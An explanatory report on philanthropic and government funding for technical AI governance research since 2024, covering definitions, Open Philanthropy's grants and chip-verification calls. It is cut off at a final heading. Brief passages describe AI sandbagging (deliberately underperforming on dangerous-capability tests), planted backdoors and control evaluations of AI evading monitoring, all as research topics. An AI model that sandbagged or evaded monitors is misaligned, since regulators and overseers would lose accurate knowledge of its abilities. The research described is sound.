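# Funding programs for technical AI governance research since 2024

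## What counts as technical AI governance research, and how is it funded?

Technical AI governance research is scientific and engineering work that helps governments, companies and treaty partners govern artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include designing a way to check which country an AI chip is in, testing a language model for a regulator, and working out how one government could prove to another what its data centres have been computing. The field studies whether a given rule can be carried out, while lawyers and political scientists debate which rules AI needs. Philanthropies, government institutes, universities and companies have all funded such work since 2024, though few of their programs fund only this work.

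*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" covers the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and "governance" covers the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. The term is recent. When Anka Reuel of Stanford University and Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford set out to map the field, they searched Google Scholar and SSRN, a repository of working papers, and found no titles or abstracts that joined the word "technical" to AI governance or regulation. They released the paper with about thirty co-authors in July 2024 and published a reviewed version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

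Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) had described the problem behind the field a month earlier in *Position*. They compared AI rules in the EU, the United States and China with the techniques then available, and found that lawmakers were relying on unfinished tools. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer must notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In 2024 no regulator had a method for checking whether someone was training a large model at all. In a talk, *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025) gave the example of watermarking, which hides a machine-readable signal in AI-generated text or images. Policymakers promoted it while its effectiveness was still uncertain.

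According to Reuel and colleagues, technical work can help in three ways. First, it can identify where governance is needed. For example, a researcher who tracks progress in AI video generation can better predict the risk from deepfakes, giving policymakers grounds to act. Second, it can inform decisions policymakers already face, as when better models of how a harm occurs let them compare a registration scheme with a disclosure rule. Third, it can enhance their options. If auditors could robustly evaluate a model just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, regulators could rely on outside audits to enforce safety requirements.

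### Six capacities and four targets

Reuel and Bucknall's team arranges the open problems in a grid. The rows are six capacities, or things that people governing AI need to be able to do. The columns are four targets: the data developers use to train and test models, computing hardware (usually called "compute"), models and algorithms, and deployment, which covers everything that happens once people use a system. The team developed the grid through interviews and focus groups, and acknowledges that the capacities overlap and do not cover everything. The table lists some of the problems in each cell.

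| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding illegal or harmful items in huge datasets | Telling AI training apart from other computing jobs | Reliable and affordable evaluations | Measuring effects on society |
| Access | Letting auditors into datasets without breaching privacy | Sharing public computing power fairly | Letting outsiders study closed models | Opening user logs to researchers |
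| Verification | Proving which data went into a model | Confirming a chip's location or its workload | Proving a model's properties | Audits that users can check; spotting AI-generated content |
| Security | Stopping the extraction of training data | Tamper-resistant hardware | Preventing theft of a model | Detecting attacks; resisting malicious retraining |
| Operationalization | Spans all four targets: turning goals into requirements, correcting systems after release | | | |
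| Ecosystem monitoring | Spans all four targets: risks, trends, environmental costs, supply chains | | | |

Assessment is the evaluation of a system's capabilities, risks and effects. If an evaluator tries to elicit a dangerous behaviour from a model and fails, the model may lack the ability, or the test may have been too weak to bring it out. Tests of behaviour therefore give only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and estimating how thorough a test is remains an open problem.

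Access is the ability of outsiders to use models, data and computing power. A company can give an auditor black-box access, which means putting questions to the model and reading the answers, or white-box access, which includes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Auditors with only black-box access can reach misleading conclusions, but sharing the weights increases the risk of theft. One proposal uses a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that keeps code and data secret from everyone else on the machine. An auditor could then run tests on the weights without being able to read them. Reuel and colleagues knew of preliminary protocols for this but no established practice.

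Verification, unlike assessment, starts from a claim. Suppose a developer claims that training on the dataset D* produced the weights W*, and a regulator wants proof. Choi and colleagues proposed a protocol for this in 2023, but its gaps remain open problems. A dishonest developer could add a small amount of harmful data, enough to plant a hidden trigger in the model, without the regulator noticing. The protocol also fails when the developer does not know all the data in advance, as happens in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. And the developer has to show the regulator its data, weights and code, which most companies refuse to do.

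Security means keeping unauthorised people out of AI systems and preventing malicious use. Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further, and a small amount of data is often enough to make it perform a harmful task. Researchers want models that resist harmful retraining but can still be retrained for ordinary purposes. In 2024 they had several early methods but little evidence that any would work in practice.

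Operationalization turns a principle into a rule that an engineer can follow. For example, lawmakers have used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for risk. But a small model with well-chosen training can outperform a larger one, and because developers now build a model in several stages of data preparation and training, it is unclear which stages should count towards the total. Ecosystem monitoring means following how AI develops and spreads, and one gap is in the records of accidents. The OECD and the non-profit Partnership on AI both compile databases of AI incidents from news articles. These databases probably miss incidents that the press didn't report, and they lack details that an investigator would need, such as which safeguards were running.

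*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists 101 example research questions across the six capacities. It describes many of the tools as speculative, so a funder in this field is often paying to find out whether a tool is feasible. Some of the tools would conflict with each other, since wide access to models makes them harder to secure. Some could also be misused. For example, a government could use a chip that reports on its workload to monitor people with legitimate uses for it.

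### The border with safety and alignment

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and safety researchers more broadly try to make the systems less likely to do harm. Reuel and colleagues distinguish technical AI governance from both because it does not directly try to make a system safer. They exclude work that improves a model's safety, performance or robustness, unless the improvement supports governance. For example, training a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack is safety research, while building a method for a regulator to confirm that a company has left its safety filter on in the released product is technical AI governance.

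This works well enough for chips and audit protocols. It works less well for security, where by the paper's own account many topics could pass for safety research. Model evaluations are harder still. A developer can use a test of whether a model can write malicious software to decide what to fix, and a regulator can use the same test to check whether the developer has met its duties. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them. *Techies Wanted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum for people with science backgrounds, lists evaluations under technical infrastructure for AI governance, alongside compute mechanisms and information security. The *Request for Proposals* on AI governance from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, lists model evaluations as an example of both technical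 AI governance and policy for frontier AI companies.

The ambiguity matters most for funding totals, because evaluations are expensive to run at scale and including them all could change the total a lot. The definition suggests a workable test based on who the funder expects to use the result. A grant counts if it funds evaluations that a regulator or an outside auditor will rely on, but not if it funds a developer's own debugging. The test is imperfect because applicants describe their purpose in whatever terms suit the call, and an inspector may end up using a method that someone developed out of scientific curiosity.

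### What the authors ask of funders

Reuel and Bucknall wrote partly for research funders and attached a two-page policy brief with four recommendations. The funding recommendation is to support technical AI governance through open calls and funding bodies, and to draw on established expertise in adjacent fields. The paper's guide for readers suggests which fields these are by sorting the problems into lists for cryptographers, cybersecurity specialists, hardware and software engineers, statisticians and two kinds of machine-learning researcher. For example, making a chip tamper-resistant requires sealing it in an enclosure that still lets the cooling and fast data links through. People who know about such enclosures may never have read anything on AI policy, and a call that circulates only among AI researchers will not reach them.

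The brief also calls on government bodies such as AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, to do their own research on technical AI governance instead of only performing evaluations. interface, a European think tank where one of the co-authors works, repeats this advice in its summary, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, and adds the EU's AI Office to the list. Such research would require funding for salaries and laboratories more than grants. The other two recommendations, that policymakers work closely with technical experts and that international summits give the subject attention, would take little money. The earlier position paper by Reuel and colleagues suggested national interdisciplinary research programs, policy fellowships and some way to address the gap between public and private pay.

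The brief includes no budget and does not rank the problems, so a funder who accepts all of it still has to choose between chips, audits and incident databases. The authors also have an interest in more funding because they work in the field, and Reuel and two of her co-authors acknowledge money from Open Philanthropy. That interest doesn't make the gaps they describe less real, since a reader can check most of them against the laws and technical papers they cite, but it is a reason to look for other evidence on how much money the gaps deserve.

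### The forms money takes

Most programs begin with a request for proposals (RFP), a public call in which a funder states what it wants to pay for and how to apply. Some RFPs limit who can apply. For example, CRAIG, a university centre on responsible AI, invites proposals only from faculty at its four partner universities. Instead of issuing an RFP, some funders look for a gap themselves and recruit people to fill it, which grantmakers call active grantmaking.

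To save time for both sides, a funder may first ask for an expression of interest (EOI), a short application used to decide whom to invite to apply in full. Coefficient Giving suggested that applicants to its AI governance call spend no more than an hour on theirs. It expected the full proposal to take invited applicants two to six hours. A staff member then investigated the grant and settled the plan and budget with the applicant. This system limits the time spent on weak ideas, but the funder makes its first cut with little information, and Coefficient Giving gave no feedback on most EOIs.

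A project grant pays for a defined piece of work. An organisation may spend general support as it chooses, and funders are more selective about giving it. Coefficient Giving held general support to a higher standard than project grants and expected the organisation's plans to stay close to what it had already done well. Few organisations can have a long record in a field that had no agreed name before 2024, so newcomers will mostly have to rely on project grants and reapply each time the money runs out.

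With a procurement contract, a government agency buys a product or service it has specified, such as a set of tests on a model, and the supplier must deliver it on the agreed terms. This suits work where the agency already knows what it wants, but it is a poor fit for most of the 101 questions. For example, nobody can yet specify a proof of training data that holds up against attempts to cheat.

Fellowships fund people instead of projects, paying them for a fixed period to do research or work in government. The position paper argues for them using US figures, which show that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and over 65% went into the private sector. Those figures come from a 2017 source, so they predate the boom in language models.

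Funders can also give compute in kind, providing time on powerful chips or access to models instead of cash. How much researchers need it is disputed. Reuel and colleagues cite a survey in which most academics did not consider computing power their main constraint, but also other studies in which a lack of it kept academics out of research on the most advanced models. An example of in-kind support from 2026 is AI Forge, a forum for university research that two US agencies, DARPA (defence research) and the National Science Foundation, are setting up. Granted AI (2026), a website about grants, reports that commercial AI companies will supply the compute and model access, on terms that the agencies' press release did not explain. Such gifts are hard to include in funding totals because outsiders rarely know what the chips would have cost.

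### Dedicated, partial and adjacent programs

Searching for the label "technical AI governance" misses relevant programs because the label is new and few funders use it. It is better to classify programs by how much of their purpose this work makes up. In a dedicated program, it is the whole purpose. In a partial program, the funder names it as one of several purposes. In an adjacent program, the funder doesn't name it, but some of the funded projects contribute to it.

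The philanthropic calls for proposals on verifying where AI chips are and what they are doing count as dedicated programs, because chip verification is a cell in the grid and the calls cover little else.

Coefficient Giving's AI governance call, which closed in January 2026, included technical AI governance as one of six subject areas, alongside others such as law and international governance. The funder defined the field similarly to Reuel and Bucknall, as technical mechanisms that make governance measures more effective or feasible, and answers to technical questions that can inform decisions. Its scope was narrower, though, because it wanted work relevant to catastrophic risks from AI. A project on copyright in training data or water use by data centres, both of which are in Reuel and Bucknall's grid, would have had little chance of funding.

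*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a research agenda for 2026 from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, is an adjacent program with its own request for proposals. It starts from the view that nobody has a scientific understanding of what makes AI systems trustworthy. Its aim is scientific rather than regulatory, but a grantee who made evaluations more reliable would be filling one of the largest gaps in the assessment row, and inspectors could use the result as readily as developers. No budget lists this kind of funding under the field's name, so the only way to find it is to read through the grants.

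## What did Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals ask for and fund?

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, ran a request for proposals on AI governance from July 2024 to 25 January 2026. Researchers in any country could propose a technical AI governance project by filling in a short form. The funder announced no budget or target number of grants, and intended to fund every proposal that cleared its general bar.

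Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended grants, and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, was the main source of the money. More than 20 other donors had also asked to hear about projects that reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and applicants could let Open Philanthropy share their applications with them. It advised that sharing an application made it substantially more likely to succeed, even though these donors did not act on most of its recommendations.

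### The six subject areas

Under technical AI governance, the funder would pay people to vet mechanisms that already existed on paper as well as to develop new ones. Coefficient Giving gave five examples:

- compute governance, which uses chips and data centres as the point of control
- model evaluations
- technical safety and security standards for AI developers
- cybersecurity for model weights
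- privacy-preserving transparency mechanisms, which would let an outsider confirm a fact about a company's model without seeing the company's secrets

These fall under four of the six capacities in Reuel and Bucknall's grid: assessment, access, verification and security. Vetting ideas also counted, and Open Philanthropy said it would welcome work arguing that a policy proposal was unfeasible or unwise.

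The other five areas called for less engineering. Policy development meant working out proposals for government policy in enough detail for officials to debate and implement them. Frontier company policy covered practices that leading AI developers could adopt or be required to follow, such as outside audits, incident reports and "red lines" at which a developer would stop scaling up a model. International AI governance dealt with coordination between states, and law covered issues such as liability and antitrust. Strategic analysis and threat modelling covered forecasts of how AI might develop and how it might cause a catastrophe.

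Applicants with technical projects had little guidance beyond one sentence and those five examples. The funder also listed seven publications, all papers or reports, as models for research projects. They included *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report on building governance features into AI hardware, and *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a study of how much computation developers use in training. The funder accepted "technical projects" too, but an engineer could reasonably conclude from the list that the funder expected written analysis more than working prototypes.

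Applicants could request funding for research, training programs, general support of an existing organisation, or "other projects". The call's examples of other projects included a database of AI incidents, a tool for monitoring what AI systems can do, and bug bounties, which pay people to find and report security flaws.

### From expression of interest to grant

Staff aimed to answer each one-hour expression of interest within three weeks and expected to answer most within one week. Once they had a full proposal, they aimed to decide within three weeks whether to investigate it. Investigations had no fixed length.

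Staff judged applications as a whole, but published six considerations:

1. Theory of change: a plausible account of how the project would make a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe.
2. Track record: success with similar projects, or evidence of promise.
3. Strategic judgement: the ability to make good decisions under uncertainty and to explain the reasoning behind them.
4. Project risks: whether the applicant had identified the most serious ways the project could fail or do harm. Staff did not want a list of every conceivable risk.
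5. Cost-effectiveness: a reasonable budget, including costs that the project would impose on other people.
6. Scale: the size of the grant, and whether to start small and renew.

At the first stage, staff looked mainly at theory of change, track record and strategic judgement. Technical feasibility was not a separate criterion, though it could come up under project risks, and the funder could consult outside advisers. A cryptographer who proposed a sound protocol without explaining how it would avert a catastrophe would probably have been rejected at the first stage.

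First grants were usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, or $200,000 to $4 million in total. If a project went well early on, Open Philanthropy might add money before the term ended. It preferred that other funders make smaller grants and suggested several, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Applicants whom those funders had turned down could still apply.

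The funder also preferred researchers who worked at, or closely with, an established institution such as a think tank or university laboratory, which could help them plan and publicise the work. Independent researchers could apply, as could people without a record of good research if their project was well defined, and experienced advisers helped their case. Staff generally discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, but would consider a new organisation for one focused project. They expected grants to projects inside for-profit companies to be fairly rare, for logistical reasons. This matters more for technical AI governance than for law or policy, because many of the people who know how to design secure chips work for chipmakers.

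Within three months, Open Philanthropy had received more applications than its staff could handle. On 16 October 2024 it announced that it would keep the call open but invite fewer applicants to continue, rejecting some proposals it would previously have taken forward. A rejection from 2025 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the funder thought the idea was weak, since the same proposal could have advanced in August 2024.

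### Which technical governance grants can be traced?

When it closed the call, the funder said it was excited about the applications it had funded, but it did not list them or give a total. The other source is the grants databases of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, where this work is grouped with alignment research and student training under the broad heading "potential risks from advanced AI". The grants discussed here are those whose title or short description matches a capacity in Reuel and Bucknall's grid. This selection involves some judgement and probably misses technical work inside larger grants.

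Open Philanthropy had funded such work before the call, including through a $154,801 grant to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for AI governance research with a focus on hardware security features. The largest grant since 2024 that is wholly for technical AI governance went to the University of Oxford. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* describes it as funding a technical AI governance program at the Oxford Martin School, with places for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. The entry does not mention the call. The grant runs for four years, longer than the one or two years the call offered for a first grant, which suggests that staff may have arranged it separately. Open Philanthropy also funded research at the Oxford initiative through a $35,000 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

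A smaller grant, to Daniel Kang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, comes closest to the engineering the call described. It funds work on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an AI audit, a developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model's weights. The auditor would then send test questions, and the developer would return the answers with a proof that the fingerprinted model had produced them. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the weights, and the developer could not swap in a safer model for the test. Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* records that the grant came through a request for proposals, and the subject suggests it was the governance call. Producing such a proof takes far more computation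 than running the model, so the method is hard to apply to the largest models.

Two other grants deal with theft and smuggling. Open Philanthropy supported a project at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government on protecting advanced AI systems from cyber theft. That grant comes to about $132,000 a year, below the size the call preferred. Good Ventures' *Institute for Security and Technology — AI Chip Export Control Initiative* describes the other grant. The institute is studying why companies fail to comply with export controls on AI chips, and how several government agencies could enforce them together. This grant is a borderline case because the work is mostly policy research, though the answers would show what a chip-tracking tool needs to do. The four grants total about $6.5 million, 83% of it for the Oxford Martin program.

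Grants for AI evaluations form a larger group, but it is less clear that they count as governance research. Open Philanthropy paid the Algorithmic Research Group to develop tests of whether AI agents can speed up AI research, and Friedrich Schiller University Jena to test whether agents can work out the structures of organic molecules. It also funded another project led by Kang, on how well agents perform hacking tasks, and its grants list includes a third grant to him, for research on AI benchmarks. Funding for work he leads totals about $2.1 million, which suggests the funder was relying on few researchers for this kind of work. It is unclear from the grant descriptions whether regulators or auditors will use the results, so these grants can't be classified as governance or safety research by intended use.

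Some money went to whole organisations, so outsiders can't tell how much of it paid for technical work. Open Philanthropy gave the research institute RAND $6 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who allocated it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) received $2.8 million in general support in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*. Three earlier general support grants that Open Philanthropy lists, from November 2024 and February 2025, bring GovAI's total to about $6.8 million. GovAI does many kinds of governance research and trains people to enter the field. Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, and a project on AI trends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) fit the grid better, since both monitor how AI is developing.

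In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed date, and "not stated" means the database entry does not link the grant to a call.

| Recipient | Purpose | Sum | Date | Call | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford, Martin School | Technical AI governance program | $5,423,018 over four years | March 2025 | Not stated | Good Ventures |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Zero-knowledge proofs for AI audits | $615,000 over two years | February 2025 | Probably the governance call | Good Ventures |
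| University of Oxford, Blavatnik School | Protecting AI systems from cyber theft | $264,666 over two years | — | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Enforcing export controls on AI chips | $240,597 | March 2025 | Not stated | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | Tests of AI agents doing AI research | $1,052,500 | — | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
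| Friedrich Schiller University Jena | Chemistry benchmark for AI agents | About $829,000 over two years | — | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois Foundation | Hacking benchmarks for AI agents | $800,000 | — | Earlier call on benchmarks | Open Philanthropy |
| Daniel Kang | Research on AI benchmarks | $680,000 | — | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch AI | General support | $4,132,488 | 2025 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
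| MIT | Research on AI trends and impacts | $3,600,000 | 2025 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | Gift, allocated to its Technology and Security Policy Center | $6,000,000 | After July 2024 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |

The grant most clearly linked to the governance call was awarded to the Carnegie Endowment in April 2025 and provides $443,732 over two years for Matt Sheehan's research on international AI governance, which is not technical work (Good Ventures, *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*). Too few grants can be traced to the call to calculate from public records what share of its money went to technical work.

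### The technical AI safety call of 2025

In early 2025, while the governance call was open, Open Philanthropy issued a separate call for technical AI safety research, with mostly different terms. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Expressions of interest were about 300 words long, and staff aimed to answer within two weeks. The deadline was 15 April 2025, but the form stayed open until 15 July, mostly for applicants whom staff had asked to revise and resubmit. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and researchers could apply for anything from the cost of using commercial models to seed money for a research institute.

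The safety call was also much more specific about the research. It listed 21 areas in five groups, and a separate page explained what a good proposal in each would contain. The funder marked eight areas as favourites and said it would hold three others to a high standard. This detail may have increased demand for the grants. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger credits the call with helping to more than triple the funder's yearly spending on technical safety, to $157 million. The list of topics was not the only cause, since he also mentions that the team adopted a faster approval process for the call and that a shortage of research ideas had eased by then.

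The safety call's stated aim was to keep AI systems from pursuing goals that nobody gave them, and it referred people with governance proposals to the governance call. This report classifies it as an adjacent program, though several of its areas would produce results that regulators need.

In one area of the call, Open Philanthropy sought tests of whether a model can hide dangerous behaviour, whether or not it ever does. Researchers worry that a future model might "sandbag", or deliberately perform badly when tested for a dangerous ability. If a law required developers to test for that ability, a sandbagging model would pass, and the regulator would not learn from the test that the model was dangerous.

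Another of the areas Open Philanthropy favoured was misbehaviour too rare for ordinary testing to catch. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion uses, an evaluator who tries a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, yet a popular product might reach a billion uses quickly. Open Philanthropy wanted methods that use a model's internal workings to estimate such a probability without waiting for the event. These methods would go beyond the lower bound that behavioural tests give, but they would require white-box access, which regulators and auditors often lack.

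The call also invited researchers to plant backdoors, or hidden triggers, in models and check whether standard safety methods could find them. An inspector faces a similar problem if a dishonest developer slips a small amount of harmful data into training. Research on robust unlearning, which tries to permanently erase dangerous knowledge from a model's weights, would help make models safer to release for download. Control evaluations, which test whether AI systems could get around measures meant to monitor and restrain them, could help an outside auditor judge a company's safeguards.

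None of the safety call's 21 areas dealt with chips, proofs of what data went into a model, or auditors' access to models, so a researcher working on verification could not have used it as a substitute for the governance call. Its overlap with governance is almost entirely in evaluation and in protecting models from misuse.

### The calls on capability evaluations

By early 2025, Open Philanthropy had three open calls that researchers designing tests of dangerous abilities could consider: governance, safety and improving capability evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as break into a computer system, rather than what it tends to do. Open Philanthropy referred people to the capability evaluations call in its safety call. It had also funded Kang's hacking tests through an earlier call for benchmarks that test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks.

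Open Philanthropy's governance call turned away proposals that would fit better under one of its other AI calls, so much of the evaluation work probably went through those. Counting only the governance call's awards would therefore understate what Open Philanthropy spent on evaluations that regulators could use, but counting every benchmark grant would overstate it, because some of the tests may serve only developers.

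### Why the call closed, and what has opened since

Coefficient Giving closed the governance call to free staff time for active grantmaking. It expected its AI governance spending to keep growing in 2026 and thought it would likely issue more AI governance calls. As of July 2026, it had not announced a date for one.

In a letter published seven weeks after the closure, Berger explains the funder's thinking, though he doesn't discuss this call. He writes that for many of the funder's best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or in effect build the organisation. This takes far more work per dollar at the start but can produce organisations able to use much larger sums later. He accepts that, as a result, spending on AI might not rise dramatically in 2026. He also warns that a funder taking this approach could start to believe it has all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors.

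The argument for active grantmaking is fairly strong in technical AI governance. Building a secure chip enclosure takes a team of engineers that may not exist yet, and a funder could wait years for one to apply. But Berger's own example of an early success suggests that active grantmaking can also miss promising projects. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that now runs several groups of about 100 people a year. Berger notes that many of the most important grantees did not look important at the start. An open call is one way to hear from such people, especially hardware and security specialists whom the funder's staff have never met. Existing grantees already had a way to reach the funder, which had always told them to contact the staff member who handled their last grant.

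Coefficient Giving has since issued calls on other subjects. One sought biosecurity proposals until 11 May 2026, for work to prevent engineered biological threats and improve the response to them. Another, on global health and wellbeing, followed in June. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), it offered $10–30 million and closed to applications on 21 August. It covers AI policy work, but focuses on how AI will affect people's health and wellbeing, particularly in low- and middle-income countries.

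The closest remaining option is Coefficient Giving's call for projects that build up the AI safety and governance fields, which was still open in August 2026. It aims to strengthen fields including AI governance, model evaluation and information security, mainly through training, events and educational material, and is not primarily meant to fund direct work in them. Someone could apply to run a course on chip security, for example, but would probably have to look elsewhere for money to build and test a secure chip.

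## What did the calls on chip verification want researchers to build?

Two other philanthropic funders offered money for building and testing secure chips. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), open until 6 October 2024, sought prototypes of a single ambitious design. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025, covered a wider range of devices. Both were dedicated programs, with a combined planned budget of $3 million to $14 million.

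Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, defined hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) as changes to AI hardware, or to the software running on it, that could make it easier to verify how people use the hardware.

### Why fund work on chips?

Developers train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Unlike datasets and algorithms, which anyone can copy almost for free, chips are physical objects that officials can count and suppliers can refuse to sell. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes a 2024 paper that makes this case for governing computing power, calling it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

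Chips can also help enforce rules about their own use. Longview Philanthropy gave two everyday examples. Apple uses hardware features to stop iPhone owners installing apps from outside its App Store, and Nvidia made some of its GPUs slower at mining cryptocurrency so gamers could still buy them.

One of the three uses the funder had in mind was enforcing US export controls on AI chips. Buyers can resell a chip after export, and smugglers can fool inspectors. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a case in which US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of staging dummy servers with serial-number stickers in place of real ones already shipped to China. A chip that could prove its location would be harder to replace with a dummy.

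Another use was protecting model weights. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but a thief can copy and reuse the resulting files. The last use was verifying international agreements. If the US and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that the other was complying, but neither would want to show a rival its models. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's call was almost entirely about verifying such agreements.

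Longview Philanthropy favoured mechanisms that could be ready within one to five years and would work on leading Nvidia GPUs. It preferred updates to firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) and parts that engineers could fit to existing chips. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add a new security feature to all leading designs, and that older chips would then stay useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Updating or retrofitting existing chips matters because a feature built into new ones would take about four to eight years to become standard.

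### Checking where a chip is

Location verification works by timing a message to the chip and back, which engineers call a ping:

1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends the result back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the round trip took.

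Because the number is random, the chip cannot prepare its reply in advance. The time the reply takes therefore limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the landmark sent the number, the signal travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay.

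The owner can add delay, for example by rerouting the traffic, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Making it look nearer would require a signal faster than light. If a chip is 2,500 km away, its reply takes at least 25 ms through fibre, whatever the owner does to the network. The rule therefore has to treat a slow reply as the owner's failure to show that the chip is where it should be.

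Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would conclude only that a chip whose reply arrives within 5 ms is at most 750 km away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could use fast private connections to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This could work if the verifier converts delays into distances using typical internet speeds, but not if it uses the speed of light. Even the speed-of-light limit doesn't show where the chip is if the owner can copy its key, because another device near the landmark could then reply in its place.

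Longview Philanthropy wanted chips located to within roughly 100 to 500 km, but a 500 km circle may cross a border. Using one landmark, 100 km accuracy would require a reply within 1 ms, so almost every data centre would need a landmark close by. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining delays from several landmarks. Each delay places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so the chip must be where the circles overlap.

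The funder described what an early prototype still lacked. The prototype relied on the server's main processor, which the chip's owner controls, so the funder suggested having the GPU sign the reply itself. The funder also wanted faster replies and tests against deliberate delays and theft of keys. It gave satellite-based methods a lower priority and was sceptical of GPS because it may be easy to fake.

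### Licences that expire

Offline licensing would make a chip lose performance unless an authority keeps approving its use. The authority signs a licence for the chip with a private cryptographic key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. When the owner loads a licence, the chip checks it and starts counting clock cycles or operations. Once the count reaches the licence's limit, the chip slows down or switches off some functions until the owner loads a new licence.

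The chip does not need an internet connection for this, since the owner can load the licence onto it by any means. Combined with location checks, licensing would enforce export controls automatically, because the authority could refuse to renew the licence of a chip in a restricted country.

How long a licence should last is partly a policy question. Petrie and Aarne point out that if licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would fix this but create more work for data centres. If the chip counts only clock cycles, an owner could also leave it idle and save up the allowance.

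Longview Philanthropy wanted researchers to prototype or improve on designs that existed only on paper. It also asked how to store the signing keys and protect them against sabotage. Anyone who stole the keys could license smuggled chips, and destroying the keys could leave lawful owners unable to renew their licenses.

### Slowing the theft of a model

A thief who breaks into a data centre still has to get the weights out. A bandwidth limiter caps how much data can leave the machine on which they are stored. Suppose that a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes (GB). Over an ordinary fast connection of 10 gigabits per second, they would leave in 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes. Through a limit of 1 megabyte (MB) per second, the same transfer takes:

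500 GB ÷ 1 MB per second = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days

That gives security staff time to notice, but it isn't safe, because a thief could still finish in less than a week. A limit of 10 kilobytes per second would extend the theft to about 19 months.

But users' answers leave by the same route. A limit of 1 MB per second allows about a million characters of plain text per second, enough for 10,000 people to receive 100 characters a second each. At 10 KB per second, only 100 people could use the model at once. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests a partial solution. Text compresses very well and weights generally do not, so a developer that compresses the model's answers could set a much stricter limit without harming users.

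Longview Philanthropy said that a basic limit is easy to write in software but much harder to secure against a foreign state or an employee with privileged access. So it offered to fund tamper-resistant limiters, and competitions in which some teams would build limiters and others would try to get past them.

### Watching the power supply

A chip's own software can report what the chip is doing, but the owner may be able to falsify the report. An analog sensor provides separate evidence by measuring a physical signal, such as power consumption, heat or electromagnetic emissions. Training, which changes a model's weights, draws power in a different pattern from inference, in which a finished model responds to users. An inspector could use power measurements to check a claim that a data centre was only serving customers.

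Longview Philanthropy wanted sensors that could tell training from inference or estimate how many clock cycles a chip had run. The sensors could be new devices, such as power monitors, or existing server parts modified to keep a secure log. Regulators could use them alone or to check other mechanisms.

The idea comes from research on side-channel attacks, in which someone learns a device's secrets by measuring its physical signals. An overly sensitive sensor could therefore leak secrets the owner wants to protect. The funder required sensors to capture only the information a specific policy needs.

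### Sealing the hardware

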